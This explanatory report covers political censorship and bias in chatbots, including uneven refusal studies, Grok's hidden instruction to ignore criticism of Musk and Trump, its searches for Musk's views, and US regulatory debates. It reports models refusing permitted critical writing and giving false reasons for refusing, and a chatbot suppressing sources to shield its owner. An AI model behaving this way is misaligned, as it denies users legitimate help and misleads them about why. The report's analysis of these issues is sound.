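American models answered nearly all of Pan and Xu's questions, but those were only requests for information. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models would help a user express criticism. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the Board through a trust and made one of the ten models tested, but had no role in the research.

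In March 2026 the researchers tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They chose five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). For each jurisdiction, they picked a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. They sent each model seven requests about each of these targets, repeated every request five times, and collected 13,524 responses. Every request was in English and came from an internet address in Australia.

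Two of the seven requests asked for critical material, one for a protest flyer and the other for a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these when the target was in a restrictive jurisdiction and 14% when it was in a permissive one. These refusals include responses in which the model wrote a flyer or limerick but praised the target or stayed neutral.

A simple comparison of averages could mislead if a few models or countries dominated the results. The Board therefore fitted a statistical model of this form:

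log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + 2.16*R* + *u*

Here *p* is the probability of a refusal, *a* is a constant, and *R* is 1 for a restrictive jurisdiction and 0 for a permissive one. The term *u* adjusts for the particular AI model, jurisdiction and target. A restrictive jurisdiction multiplied the odds of refusal, *p*/(1 − *p*), by about 8.6. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

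The average also hides a wide spread. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for critical material. GPT-5.2 refused 23% for permissive jurisdictions and 24% for restrictive ones, so it was cautious but nearly even-handed. Llama 4 Maverick went from 0% to 30%, Gemini 3 Pro from 1% to 30%, and the version of Claude Sonnet in the test from 16% to 59%. (One table in the Board's report conflicts with some of these figures. It gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan, and its figures for GPT-5.2 average about 31% across the permissive jurisdictions, not 23%. The rates for individual models are therefore less certain than the overall averages.)

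Claude Sonnet wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia or King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. These results apply to the versions the Board tested, and by July Quelle and colleagues were already testing newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The other requests produced no such gap. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether a leader had done a good job, models refused 41% of the time for both groups of jurisdictions. For both groups, they also refused more than 90% of requests to justify violence or write satire about it.

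### The reasons models gave

Some refusals cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against Thailand's king on the ground that it would break lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the monarch a crime. Other refusals mentioned the user's safety, and many of Llama 4 Maverick's gave no reason.

Some refusals referred to a rule that the model did not follow elsewhere. Claude Sonnet's stated reason for refusing to write a flyer against Turkey's president was that it could not target any political figure "regardless of country", but it did write the flyers against Trump and Charles. The Board warns that a model's explanation is not a reliable account of why it refused. A user who receives a confident explanation may therefore believe in a company policy that does not exist.

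The Board can't say what caused the gap. Models may have learned from their training text to associate certain rulers with legal danger. Post-training may have led them to avoid the topic of protests in general, or companies may have responded to legal risk or government pressure. Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects. Taiwan's results suggest that speech laws are only part of the explanation, because Taiwan protects political speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive jurisdictions.

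The flyer request said that a protest was taking place in, for example, Thailand, but not that the user was in Australia. A model might reasonably have inferred that the user was in Thailand and could go to prison, which would be a more innocent explanation for a refusal. The Board emphasises that restrictions can reach people in free countries. Its results show that a user in Australia can receive such a refusal, but not that a model would still refuse if told where the user was. The researchers switched off the cloud providers' extra filters and did not test consumer apps, where refusal rates could be higher or lower.

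The companies have said little. The Associated Press reported that several had not immediately replied to its questions about the study (*AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech*, 2026). A month later, Osmonbekov reported that Meta had declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not responded (*'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, 2026). Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert argues that the findings deserve serious attention but stresses that nobody has established the cause (*Chilling Political Dissent*, 2026).

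### Refusal and omission

Both studies mainly counted refusals, which misses cases where a model answers but leaves something out. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) measured refusal and omission separately in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They call refusal "hard censorship" and omission "soft censorship", but don't assume that either is intentional. They analysed 156,486 responses in which 14 models from several countries described 2,371 political figures in up to six languages.

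Refusals made up 3.3% of the responses. Some were error messages, and others were stock replies repeated word for word. Both suggest a filter outside the model. The rest varied in wording and probably came from post-training. Not all refusals were suspicious, because some were only statements that the model had no information about the person asked about.

Omission is harder to measure because someone has to decide what an answer should have contained. Noels and colleagues based this decision on agreement between models. They used another AI model to check whether each description accused the person of an international crime, such as genocide, or credited them with opposing one. They did the same for human rights and the United Nations' development goals. If at least 80% of the models that described a person mentioned a point, the researchers counted its absence from any other model's description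 of that person as an omission. Among 310 people from one group of developed countries whom most models linked to a crime, GPT-4o left out a crime for 9%.

Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese political figures but often left out relevant information about them, so counting only refusals would make it look open. The evidence for these omissions is thin, because they were judged against points that the models agreed on, and there was such a point for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter answers than most models, which left less room for detail. Most of the models that set the standard were Western, and if those models all leave out the same point, the method does not count it as an omission.

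When a chatbot refuses a question, the user knows that something is missing and can try another chatbot or a search engine, but nothing alerts the user when an answer leaves something out. Someone who reads that China manages its internet according to law may believe they have learned how the system works. They would notice that the Great Firewall is missing only if they already knew about it, and people who ask for a basic explanation are the least likely to know. A chatbot that gives a false reason for refusing can also mislead users, but they still know that their question went unanswered.

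### When a refusal is reasonable

Some refusals protect users from bad information. If a voter asks for the registration deadline and the chatbot answers from memory with the date from the last election, the voter could lose the chance to vote. A chatbot that declined and linked to the election office would delay them by only a few minutes. This argument applies to facts that change and that an official source can supply. It is a much weaker reason to refuse to describe a candidate's record or explain a disputed policy.

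Refusals can also make propaganda harder to produce. In their main test, Quelle and colleagues asked models to write posts promoting harmful claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments. They excluded claims that a fact-check had rated true. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided spreading the claim in 91.0% of its responses, while Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral, did so in only 9.3%. A smaller Mistral model made up and added a detail about turning pathogens into weapons. But many of the models that did well also declined to write harmless political posts, so part of their success came from avoiding politics in general.

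A fair test of a refusal is whether the model applies the same rule to similar requests. The models' refusals to justify violence mostly pass, because they declined at similar rates whichever government the user named, but Claude Sonnet's refusals to write flyers do not. Concern for a protester in Bangkok is a good reason to warn the user about Thai law, but a model can give that warning and still write the flyer for someone in Brisbane.

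## Grok's instructions about which sources to ignore

An operator can also let a chatbot answer a question but restrict the sources it uses. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to ignore sources accusing Musk or President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users published the wording and the company confirmed it, whereas researchers who study refusals usually have to guess at the instruction behind them.

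### The February 2025 instruction

xAI had just released a new model, Grok 3, which Musk promoted as "maximally truth-seeking". Users soon found that it would criticise him. As The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports, Grok called Musk the biggest source of misinformation on X, the social network he also owns. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it put Trump first, and xAI added an instruction not to comment on such cases. The company was therefore already using the prompt to fix embarrassing answers.

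On 23 February, a user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of another instruction. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes it as "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Walls wrote, in a post that Latin Times reproduced, that the line was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. The instruction was easy to find. eWeek reports that a user asked Grok to print all the instructions it followed when finding sources for the question "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?"

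A model can make up instructions when a user asks it to recite them, so screenshots alone would be weak evidence. But Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder and its head of engineering, confirmed the line. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports his explanation that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin added that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

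Outsiders could check only part of this account. Euronews (2025) found that the line was gone and that Grok now answered the question with "Elon Musk", without qualification. But no public record shows who wrote the line or why nobody stopped it.

Babuschkin also argued that the episode showed the value of keeping prompts open. That is partly fair, since users could read the instruction and the company then withdrew it. But The Decoder notes that the same prompt included a rule that Grok must never display its instructions. Babuschkin said this rule stopped the text from appearing in ordinary replies by accident.

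By 13 April, Grok had stopped naming Musk or Trump and answered that it was difficult to identify the largest source of misinformation. The Decoder got this answer from both Grok 2 and Grok 3, even after rephrasing the question, and suspected a deliberate change. The change may have been deliberate, but new instructions, further post-training or different search results could each have produced it. The cautious answer is also easier to defend, because the "biggest spreader" depends on whether one counts false posts, their readers or the harm they do.

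### How one sentence excludes a class of sources

An operator can change a model's answers without retraining it by adding a line to its prompt. For each question, the software combines the operator's instructions, the user's words and any retrieved pages into one text, and the model predicts a reply from all of it. A sentence added to the search instructions is therefore present every time the model uses search, and deleting it removes the effect just as quickly. "A single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people," Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek (2025).

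Suppose a search about misinformation on X returns ten pages, four of which contain accusations that Musk spreads it. The model may receive all ten, but it is instructed to disregard those four. The other six might discuss automated accounts or foreign propaganda. An answer based on those six would not show the user that the model had ignored the other four.

The February line also excluded pages based on their conclusions, regardless of quality. It would exclude both a careful count of Musk's false posts and an anonymous rumour, but keep an unsupported defence of him. A rule against anonymous blogs, by contrast, would affect pages on both sides.

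Still, a written instruction is weaker than a filter that removes pages before the model reads them. The model may not follow the instruction consistently, and it can still draw on what it learned in training. In an archived conversation that Euronews examined, Grok's output revealed the instruction but still described Musk as "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation. One conversation doesn't show how often the instruction changed an answer.

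### Distrust of the media

In May 2025, Grok began inserting comments about the unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about subjects such as baseball and taxes. Czopek reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt. The company promised to post Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review.

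xAI itself published the next controversial instruction. In early July, it told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, notes that an update two months earlier had gone less far, warning Grok only against automatic deference to mainstream authority or media.

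The effect of the July instruction depends on what the model treats as a subjective viewpoint. Read narrowly, the instruction covers opinion columns, where some caution is sensible, and leaves factual reporting alone. But a newspaper investigation concluding that a minister misled parliament contains both evidence and judgement, and the model might discount all of it. The instruction also applies only to the media, not to think tanks, companies or posts on X.

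Users soon accused Grok of moving to the right. One said that it had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new prompt was responsible. The timing fits his explanation, but users tend to share the most striking replies, and nobody in the report had compared a large set of answers from before and after the change.

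On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler, and xAI temporarily took it offline. Experts told Czopek that Grok's instructions and its training material, which included posts from X, had probably both contributed. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Both explanations could be true, since looser instructions would give a hostile user more to exploit.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

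xAI released Grok 4 the next day, and users noticed that it often looked up Musk's posts before answering contested questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a test that the programmer Simon Willison ran. When asked to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine, Grok searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)" and used Musk's position as a source. Other users saw similar searches on abortion and immigration, but a question about the best type of mango produced none.

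The published system prompt did not instruct Grok to consult Musk's opinions. For controversial subjects, it instructed Grok to look for a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders". Willison thought the most likely explanation was that the model had information that xAI built it and Musk owned xAI, and so used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own. The response also depended on the wording of the question. Grok gave a longer answer with arguments on both sides when asked "Who should one support?", but searched for an opinion to adopt when asked "Who do you support?"

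xAI largely confirmed this explanation. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company.

Someone who has read a model's complete prompt may still be unable to predict which sources it will favour, because post-training and what the model has learned about its maker can influence its searches without any written instruction. Users discovered that Grok was looking up Musk's views only because it displayed its search terms and a log of its reasoning. If xAI had published the prompt but hidden the searches, outsiders would have seen an instruction to consult all sides and no sign that Grok was consulting Musk.

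xAI changed the prompt twice within days. By 13 July, it had added a note that drawing opinions from its developers' public statements was not the policy it wanted for a truth-seeking AI, and that it was working on a fix to the model itself. Two days later, it told Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis", and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Such an instruction may stop the searches, but it can't remove whatever the model learned about Musk in training.

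On 15 July, xAI also instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own "identity, behavior, or preferences" and to avoid searching in these cases. Users had asked Grok for its surname, and because it had none, it searched the web and found a viral meme that called it "MechaHitler". The instruction is a reasonable way to keep the meme out of answers about Grok's name. Read literally, though, it also requires Grok to distrust independent reports about its behaviour, including reports that it searches for Musk's posts. Outsiders can at least see and criticise the wording because xAI published it.

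### Prompts and system cards

The Independent's *Elon Musk's Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread* contrasted Grok's public prompt with the practice of some more closed companies. But xAI was less open than its rivals about how it had built the model. The Decoder noted in July 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic routinely released system cards, which describe a model's training data, alignment methods and test results, while xAI had not released any.

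A system prompt would show an instruction like the one from February, which a system card might leave out. A system card may describe post-training that affects answers but does not appear in the prompt. Neither document lists the pages a system retrieves for a particular question.

### What US agencies ask of AI companies

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers language models that federal agencies buy. Its two principles require models to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and to be politically neutral (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A hidden instruction to ignore criticism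 of two political figures would probably break this rule.

*White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described diversity, equity and inclusion as the order's main target. The order's stated reason, quoted by MeriTalk, is that such principles lead to "the suppression or distortion of factual information".

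Vought, who directs the White House budget office, issued his memo in December 2025 to turn the order into purchasing rules. Agencies must ask every seller for an acceptable use policy, a summary card describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that decides it needs more can ask for system prompts, details of post-training and content filters, results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one, including US states. It can also ask for features that show where an answer came from.

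An agency can therefore buy a chatbot without seeing its system prompt. If the agency does obtain the prompt, the memo does not require anyone to publish it. Under the memo, agencies should also avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's parameters. The guidance is much milder than the order's title suggests, and Axios compared it to how the government would handle high-risk contracts.

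Neutrality is also hard to enforce. Lawfare points out that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual and that their answers vary randomly. An agency would therefore have to repeat its questions many times. Vought's examples of bias tests include paired prompts on political topics, such as the same request about a Republican and a Democrat. These could reveal unequal treatment but would not show whether both answers left out the same fact.

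The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and told them to amend existing contracts where practicable. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) put the guidance into effect at the Department of Energy in May. National security systems are exempt, but the memo encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

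### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has proposed a policy that would also cover chatbots sold to the public. A second executive order, signed in December 2025, directed the FTC to explain how that law applies when a state requires companies to alter a model's truthful outputs. The FTC (2026) published the proposal on 1 July, after a 2–0 vote.

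The argument rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that companies present their systems, openly or by implication, as accurate and objective, so consumers reasonably expect answers that aim to be both. A company that deliberately steers answers towards another goal without disclosing it may therefore be deceiving its customers. Errors caused by the limits of the technology generally don't count as deception.

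A company could avoid the charge by disclosing its aims, but it could not bury the disclosure in its terms of service. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that the company would have to make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of the ones its customers would expect.

Complying with a state law would be no defence. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which can make developers liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems. The FTC thinks a developer might respond by altering accurate answers. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses might therefore violate federal law. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it.

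Grok's February instruction seems to fit the theory fairly well. xAI advertised a truth-seeking product while the product's prompt included an instruction to ignore criticism of its owner. The company could reply that users were free to read the prompt, but text that users must coax out of the chatbot would hardly count as a prominent disclosure. If an employee really acted alone, the company may not have intended the change. The Grok 4 searches are a weaker case because xAI described them as unintended.

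FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wanted evidence from the public about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" and presented the FTC's proposed policy as a way to advance American dominance in AI. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, called the proposal an important step but wanted it to cover foreign propaganda too. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) asks the FTC to require a label on answers that rely heavily on sources controlled by hostile states. The label would let users judge a source without the government deciding whether its claims are true.

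Such a label could work for retrieved pages if companies kept a good list of state outlets. It would be much harder to apply to answers drawn from training data. Waight and colleagues found that most of the text matching Chinese state media in their corpus was on other websites, so a list of outlets would miss it.

### The free-speech objections

Even some critics of the FTC's proposal accept that ordinary consumer law covers AI. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that AI products have no exemption from Section 5. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in their joint *Comments* (2026), approve of earlier FTC cases against specific false claims, such as a company's claim that its chatbot could replace a lawyer. They want the FTC to withdraw the proposal because under it the agency would judge the content of AI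 answers as well as the advertising.

Their constitutional argument is that a developer's choices about which answers to reward in post-training are a form of expression. A developer can't make a useful chatbot without these choices, so there is no unaltered, neutral version for the FTC to restore. The three groups rely on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated social media companies' selection and arrangement of posts as protected speech. If the FTC can penalise a chatbot for putting other aims ahead of accuracy, they argue, it could make a newspaper change its editorial policy or print an official disclaimer. A later administration could use the same power over answers about climate change or vaccines.

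They also object to the disclosure the FTC wants, which would require companies to describe their own values as a departure from accuracy. The groups compare this to forcing someone to profess a belief. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) makes a similar objection, warning against a "Federal Truth Commission". Calvert calls the premise speculative and notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical.

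The argument that no model is neutral is a strong objection to a general accuracy standard, but it is less persuasive against a narrow case comparing an advertisement that promises unfiltered answers with an instruction to filter them. A regulator could make that comparison without deciding whether Musk spreads misinformation. The three groups' position allows for this, since they accept that the government may be able to require factual disclosures from a company that misled customers about its product's design. They also concede that the 2025 order may well be lawful where the government is choosing what to buy.

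As an alternative, they suggest requiring companies to disclose the system prompts of commercial models. The text already exists, so a company would not have to characterise its own politics. The 2025 order already lets government suppliers disclose their ideological judgements this way. In a 2026 study that the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some degree of prompt transparency. Such a rule would probably have exposed the February line in Grok's prompt sooner, but would not have revealed Grok 4's searches. The groups also cite research showing that experts disagree about how reliably system prompts control a model.

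The public comment period on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final statement would create no new legal duty. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), from the law firm BCLP, notes that policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The FTC could still sue a company under Section 5, but a court would decide for itself whether hidden steering counts as deception.

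## Counting the distinct claims in models' answers

The February line in Grok's prompt deliberately excluded sources, but answers can also narrow without such an instruction if a model keeps repeating the same few facts about a subject. A user can't detect this from one answer, only by collecting many answers about the same subject and counting the distinct claims in them. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) did this in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* for 27 models from four families (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT) and compared the answers with the pages that an ordinary Google search returned.

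### From answers to claims

The researchers chose 155 topics. Some were general, such as free speech and nuclear weapons, and the rest, such as the Berlin Wall, were mostly people and events from 12 countries. For each topic, they sent every model 200 differently worded requests, because a single wording might have drawn out the same stock passage every time. The request templates came from real ChatGPT conversations in which people wanted information or factual writing. Each model answered each request once from memory and once with retrieval, which produced 1.7 million responses.

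Llama 3.1 70B then split the responses into single claims, three sentences at a time. A sentence stating that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 after dividing the city for 28 years would yield two claims. The responses contained 69.5 million claims, or about 41 each.

Next, software grouped claims that had the same meaning, which meant that each implied the other. "The Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Wall came down" belong together. "The Wall fell in November 1989" doesn't belong with them because, although it implies both, neither implies it.

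This is stricter than comparing embeddings, the usual method in this field. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Wright and colleagues point out that "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added contradict each other but have an embedding similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical.

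An automatic check of the grouping, which the researchers had calibrated against human judgements, scored the groups 4.08 out of 5 for holding together, but put the rate of claims wrongly left outside their group at about 14%. Each such error counts a repeated claim as a new one. These errors may inflate the count somewhat more for the web pages, because many different authors wrote them and probably worded the same fact in more ways.

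### The effective number of claims

A plain count of the groups would treat a claim that appears once like a claim that appears in every answer. The researchers therefore used a score that ecologists use to measure the variety of species:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group *i*. The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy. Its exponential is the effective number of claims, which is the number of equally common claims that would give the same entropy.

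Suppose a model makes four different claims about a topic, each equally often. The entropy is ln 4, so the score is 4. If one claim instead accounts for 70% of the total and the other three for 10% each, the entropy is about 0.94 and the score is about 2.6. Both cases contain four claims, but in the second a user will mostly see one of them. Doubling the number of equally common claims doubles the score but raises the entropy by only 0.69.

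The number of claims in the sample matters too. With a repetitive model, a few hundred claims may reveal nearly everything it has to offer, while a varied model would still be producing new ones. Equal samples would then understate the difference between them. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how completely each sample covered its source:

*V* = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ / ((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)]

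In this formula, *n* is the number of claims, *f*₁ is the number of groups seen once and *f*₂ is the number seen twice. If 100 claims include 20 groups seen once and 10 seen twice, coverage is about 80%. The researchers cut every model's sample to the lowest coverage any model reached on that topic. The web pages often fell below that level, so their scores are probably too low relative to the models'.

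### Models compared with web search

For comparison, the researchers took 20 pages per topic from Google in August 2025, leaving out social media, PDFs and very short pages. Nearly all the models scored lower than these pages. In a regression that allowed for differences between models, the estimated averages were about 1,055 effective claims per topic for answers from memory, 1,794 for answers with retrieval and 2,366 for the search pages.

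The estimated gain from retrieval is precise, at 739 claims, give or take 34. The size of the gap between search and memory is very uncertain, at 1,311 claims, give or take 1,284, presumably because search enters the regression as a single system. The gap is barely statistically significant.

The comparison is also between 200 answers and 20 whole pages. Few people read that many answers or pages, so the result is more about the range of claims available to the public than about what one person learns from one question.

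Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, reached a similar result by a different method. Using real ChatGPT questions that a search engine could plausibly have answered, they compared how widely ChatGPT's answers and Google's results spread out in embedding space. Google's top five results were slightly more varied, scoring 1.052 against 1.027 for ChatGPT's answers. The practical meaning of such a small difference is hard to interpret, but it held when they used only Google's top result. On creative topics, ChatGPT's answers were more varied than Google's results (1.190 against 1.114).

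Retrieval may help less in real products than in Wright and colleagues' experiment. They shuffled the relevant paragraphs so that different requests would draw on different text, while a commercial system may give everyone much the same pages. They also warn that the benefit could disappear if language models wrote the retrieved pages.

Larger models made less varied claims. The regression estimate of claim diversity was about 1,643 for small models (up to 8 billion parameters), 1,366 for medium ones and 1,223 for large ones (27 billion or more). The study doesn't establish why, though the researchers cite evidence that larger models memorise more of their training text.

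Newer models gave more varied answers in three of the four families, and variety rose sharply with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. In a later version of the paper, GPT-5's effective number is more than five times GPT-4o's. Qwen models hardly changed, and the largest Llama models became less varied. Some of the improvement may come from longer, more detailed answers, because the correction for coverage does not control for length.

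### English and local knowledge

Retrieval added more variety to answers on topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than to answers on topics from other countries. It also tended to add more variety for countries about which the Google search, run from the United States, returned more varied pages (a correlation of 0.73).

To find out whose knowledge the models had learned, the researchers split Wikipedia articles into claims, in English and in each country's own language. They matched these with the claims models had made from memory and calculated the effective number for the matched claims alone. In five of the eight countries with a local language to compare, the answers reflected significantly more of English Wikipedia than of the local one. The other three showed no clear difference.

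The models answered in English, so the result applies to people who ask in English. Someone who asks in Portuguese might get more from Portuguese sources. The researchers also picked only topics with a reasonably good English Wikipedia article, which gave the models more English claims to match. The gap still matters for an English speaker reading about a Korean uprising, for example, because a fact recorded only in Korean is less likely to reach them.

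### Less variety or fewer errors?

Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true. It is better for 200 answers to give one date for the fall of the Berlin Wall than five, even though the score would be lower. Some of the variety on the web is rumour, error and outdated information, and it is good for a model to filter these out. The grouping method also gives some reason to think less variety can be better, because it comes from work by Farquhar and colleagues (2024) on detecting hallucinations, which treats widely varying answers to a question as a warning that the model is making things up.

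The reply works less well for questions with several good answers. The Decoder gives an example from the AI researcher Andrew Peterson. If a user asks what causes inflation and the model answers "monetary policy", the model has left out supply shocks and other explanations that economists take seriously, even though its answer isn't a hallucination.

A model's answers may contain fewer distinct claims than search pages because they leave out errors or because they leave out true claims. To tell which, a researcher would have to judge the claims. Suppose the search pages on a topic contain 100 distinct claims, of which 30 are false, and the model's answers contain 60, of which 3 are false. The model is more accurate, but its answers contain 57 true claims, while the search pages contain 70. If both had contained the same number of true claims, the model's lower variety would have meant only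 fewer errors. The effective number can also be recalculated using only claims that are true and relevant. For disputed questions, the researcher would need a list of seriously defended positions and would count how many appear.

Related research suggests that this could change the result. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Shypula and colleagues that overall variety can fall without reducing variety among high-quality responses. The comparison with Wikipedia suggests otherwise, because most of a decent Wikipedia article is true and the models still omitted much of the local-language material. Neither result shows how much of the gap with web search consists of errors.

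### Similar answers from different models

A user who finds one chatbot too narrow can try another, but this helps only if the second gives a different answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with 100 open-ended requests adapted from real conversations. They collected 50 responses per request from every model and reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

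Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page, but they come from the same company, so this is weaker evidence that models from different developers agree.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject, a language and a style, so the similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between responses to unrelated requests is too low a baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61.2% of pairs above 0.8, even with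 a setting meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate that the shared request would explain, so some real convergence remains.

They also rechecked the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. The responses had seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but in 2,150 of the original responses, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. In 750 responses from 15 mostly newer models, the effective number of comparisons, by the same formula as above, was 6.23. Many of those comparisons came from responses that offered a list, and among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. The correction makes the answers to this request look more alike, although time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects tested.

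People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study collected enough usable human responses to show whether models make the comparison more often. For standard creativity tests, however, Wenger and Kenett found that models' responses were much more similar to one another than people's were, according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, a 2026 paper on legal judgement.

On factual topics, the models differ more than the embedding scores suggest. Wright and colleagues compared the most varied model from each family and found large differences in which claims they made and how often, so asking several models may well widen what a user learns. Every model differed even more from the search pages. When the researchers applied Jiang and colleagues' measure to their own data, the effects of retrieval and model size disappeared, which suggests embeddings are not sensitive enough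 to detect differences between claims.

Qiu and colleagues tested the same problem directly on 15 open-weight models released from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, which suggested that they were converging. But the distance rose by 9.6% when the researchers matched responses sentence by sentence, a method that agreed better with human judgements of meaning. Individual models, however, repeated themselves more. Wright and colleagues found more variety in most newer models, but they varied the wording of the request, whereas Qiu and colleagues repeated identical requests. A newer model could give more similar answers to one wording and still give more varied answers across 200 different wordings.

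### Shared text and shared preferences

Developers train their models on much of the same text, including Common Crawl and Wikipedia, so a statement that dominates this text becomes a likely answer in every model trained on it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may also share data pipelines or train on text generated by other models, but they do not determine the cause.

Preference training, the part of post-training in which people or automated raters compare answers, could narrow the range of answers further. If raters slightly favour the familiar explanation of inflation, repeated training can make a model almost certain to give it. When several developers use similar raters and guidelines, their models are likely to give the same explanation. Jiang and colleagues found that automated raters' scores agreed less well with human ratings when people considered the answers about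 equally good, so training may reward one good answer at the expense of another.

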